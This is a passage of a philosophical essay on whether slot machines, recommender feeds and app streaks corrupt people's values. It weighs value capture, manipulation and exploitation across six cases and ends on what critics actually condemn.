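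Nguyen's work suggests an answer, because it defends games. Ordinary life is full of vague and conflicting aims, but in a game people know exactly what they are trying to do and how well they are doing it. Nguyen calls this an "existential balm". The trouble begins when people carry that simplicity into the rest of their lives. By this test, the woman with two jobs who plays for an evening and then returns to her own concerns has had a rest, while Mollie, who cashed in her life insurance to keep playing, has given up a good part of her ordinary life for the game.

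The best defense of Mollie's machine is that her life might have been unbearable without it, and outsiders should be slow to deny that. But if her losses are among the things she wants to forget, the gambling causes some of the distress it relieves.

### Recommendations that help, and people who are glad they changed

Brown has a more hopeful argument for recommender systems. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realized she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and Spotify offered her a playlist labeled "sapphic". The recommendations prompted her to question her sexuality, but she reached her own conclusion.

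Brown also imagines a woman named Farah, a progressive Muslim from a conservative family. Her feed fills with posts for conservative Muslim women, so she concludes she must be behaving like one, and sees less of her relatives to resist it. But the posts may be based only on which part of London she lives in. Brown therefore wants recommender systems to explain their recommendations. That would help Farah, though engineers can't yet explain the most complex systems well.

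A critic can reply that House was lucky, because software that optimizes for engagement cannot distinguish her from Farah. But her story is also a problem for critics who want feeds to follow stated preferences. Brown points out that House would hardly have asked for a sapphic playlist before she knew that it might interest her. A feed that showed people only what they requested could spare them some compulsion, but it would also prevent discoveries like hers.

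House is glad about the change, and so are many people whose values a product may have made worse. Nguyen accepts that a person whose values have been captured can be wholehearted and energetic, like a businessman who cares only about money. Frankfurt's test can't show that anything is wrong with him, because he wants what he wants to want.

Nguyen argues that someone who adopts a score as his goal has still lost something, because people live better when they adjust their values to their own experience, and they can't adjust a score that someone else controls. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he was miserable trying to advance up the standard difficulty scale. He enjoyed climbing once his goal was to move elegantly. An Instagram user can try a similar change, but she can't change how the app counts likes, and she will see the number every time she opens it. On this view, we should ask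 whether she would notice if her new goal made her miserable, and whether she would then revise it.

This is a better test than asking whether she approves, but people with different outlooks won't all accept it. A monk who follows his order's rule exactly as written may regard adjusting it to suit his feelings as a failure. Nguyen claims only that value capture has a drawback people overlook, not that it is always wrong. The monk could agree and still think that following the rule is well worth it.

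### Six cases

These disagreements matter more in some cases than in others.

The clearest case is a gambler who joins a self-exclusion scheme but keeps getting offers of free spins until she returns. Almost everyone condemns the casino. Bhargava and Velasquez could call it exploitation, since reminders of an addiction can revive the craving years later. A libertarian can object that the casino ignored the gambler's decision to exclude herself. But Susser and colleagues would struggle to call it manipulation. They discuss a man who openly tries to make a recovering alcoholic relapse so that he can beat her to a promotion, and they say this isn't manipulation because she knows what he is doing.

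A skeptic could still say that the gambler's values are intact. The more serious limitation of the case is that the casino's offense was sending her the offers, and offers for poker would have been just as bad. Agreement about her case is therefore weak evidence about the design of slot machines.

If a 13-year-old watches a video feed in bed until one in the morning, few people would defend it as they might defend an adult's free choice. Bhargava and Velasquez note that someone her age can't legally gamble or buy cigarettes but faces few barriers online, and that she would lose a good deal by staying offline. *Beyond Algorethics* (2025) argues that recommender systems have an especially strong effect on young people's ability to think for themselves.

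Nearly everyone would want her to go to sleep, but they would disagree about whether the feed was corrupting her values, many of which she hasn't formed yet. Nguyen's theory helps here because it covers people who are still working out what they care about and adopt a ready-made value as a shortcut. If she learned to judge her days by how many people watched her videos, many parents would call that corruption. A skeptic would answer that teenagers have always borrowed values from their classmates and that she mainly needs more sleep. They disagree about what she would have come to care about without the feed, which nobody knows.

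An adult who scrolls for an hour a day and mildly regrets it is a weaker case. Brown could say that the feed frustrates this user's second-order desires. Bhargava and Velasquez wouldn't call her addicted, and an economist might see an hour of cheap entertainment. They could all agree that she would rather have read a book. They differ over how much a desire has to trouble someone before "corruption" is the right word. If her hour counts as corruption, so does a second helping of dessert that someone mildly regrets, and most people would probably find that absurd.

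Her case would look somewhat worse if the platform were withholding an easy remedy. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) wanted feeds to ask for their preferences at the start and let them change those preferences later. One participant doubted that this would be the most profitable choice for a platform. A company that refused such controls to protect its revenue would deserve more blame, but the woman's values would be unchanged.

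People with different moral views will judge a woman differently if she plays slot machines every Saturday, stays within her budget and looks forward to it all week. Most economists and most players would say that nothing is wrong. A Methodist who thinks gambling is sinful might say that playing has taught her to hope for money she hasn't earned. Facts about the woman can't settle this disagreement, because it is about whether an activity can corrupt someone who calmly approves of it.

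Evidence could settle a smaller dispute. The machine presents losses as wins, so she may think she wins far more often than she does, and Susser and colleagues could say that its designers are manipulating her even though she is content. If someone explained the trick to her and she enjoyed the next Saturday just as much, the complaint about deception would lose most of its force, but the Methodist's complaint would be unaffected.

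Over a year, a streaming service has led a listener from folk songs to electronic music, and she loves it. Her values have changed, but hardly anyone would call the change corruption. Nguyen learned to love jazz from a friend, and suspects the friend would have been disappointed if their tastes had still matched exactly ten years later. By that standard, the listener is doing well if she has begun to find music that the service never suggested. Someone devoted to the folk tradition the listener grew up with might still see a loss.

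Suppose listeners then learned that the service had secretly promoted electronic music because the fees it paid for that music were lower. Susser and colleagues would call that manipulation, and many listeners would be angry. Yet her taste would be the same as if the service had recommended the music for its quality. They would be angry about the company's conduct, and she might reasonably keep the playlist.

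The last case is a language app, such as Duolingo, that counts how many days in a row a learner has practiced. Snapchat's streaks count the consecutive days on which two friends exchange photographs, and Bhargava and Velasquez list them among the features that make social media addictive. Nguyen observes that people choose Duolingo because its points and levels help them practice when their willpower fails. Very similar features can therefore work against one person's priorities and support another's. For many learners, a streak is a commitment device that gets them to do more of what they value.

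Jane McGonigal, whom Nguyen cites, thinks such features do good because they make dull tasks fun. Nguyen would ask whether the streak still serves the learner's original aim. A man might keep his streak for 400 days by repeating the easiest Spanish lesson just before midnight, and leave a dinner with Spanish friends early to do it. He may be proud of his record, but keeping the streak has replaced learning Spanish as his aim. McGonigal's admirers and Nguyen's could probably agree about him if they knew whether he would abandon the streak once it stopped helping him learn.

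### What people condemn

People who agree that a company has behaved badly may be condemning it for something other than corrupting people's values. According to an essay from the Prindle Institute, it is less settled how these technologies are bad for people and how the companies wrong them, and addiction is only one way to describe the problem. *Is the Attention Economy Noxious?* instead assesses the whole market in which people exchange their attention for media.

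We can test what people are condemning by removing the other wrongs from a case. Suppose the self-excluded gambler plays with free credits, understands how the machine works, and visits a venue that earns nothing from her. The venue invited her back, and she loses only the evenings she had asked it to help her protect. People who objected only to the financial harm, deception or exploitation now have little to condemn. The libertarian still objects, because the venue disregarded the gambler's request. But if nobody had promised to keep her out and she had just walked in through an open door, the libertarian would have no objection either. Only people who think it bad in itself that she can't live by what she cares about would still be troubled.

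Suppose, similarly, that the child sleeps well, sees no advertisements and is cheerful, but no longer cares about anything except her feed. The philosopher Kathryn Lawson would still object. Her paper *Simone Weil, the attention economy, and the annihilation of autonomy* argues that social media algorithms reshape people's minds and replace real attention, which Weil considered essential to ethics and truth, with a hollow substitute. This is a charge of corruption in the full sense, and many parents would agree with it. But it depends on a view of what a mind is for. Someone who thinks a good life is a contented one could accept all the facts about the girl and see only a happy child with narrow interests.

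Much of the agreement in the clearest cases is about harm, deception, exploitation or ignored requests. People can reach what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement for such different reasons, but this guarantees only that they agree the company did wrong, not that it corrupted anyone's values.

When a product overrides a woman's values, critics could get closer to agreement by setting blame aside and asking whether it weakened the influence of her own priorities on what she does, in a way she rejects. The Methodist and the libertarian could both answer yes, even if they disagreed about whether anyone had wronged her. No similar question is available if the product changed her values and she approves of the change, because observers then have to judge the new values themselves.
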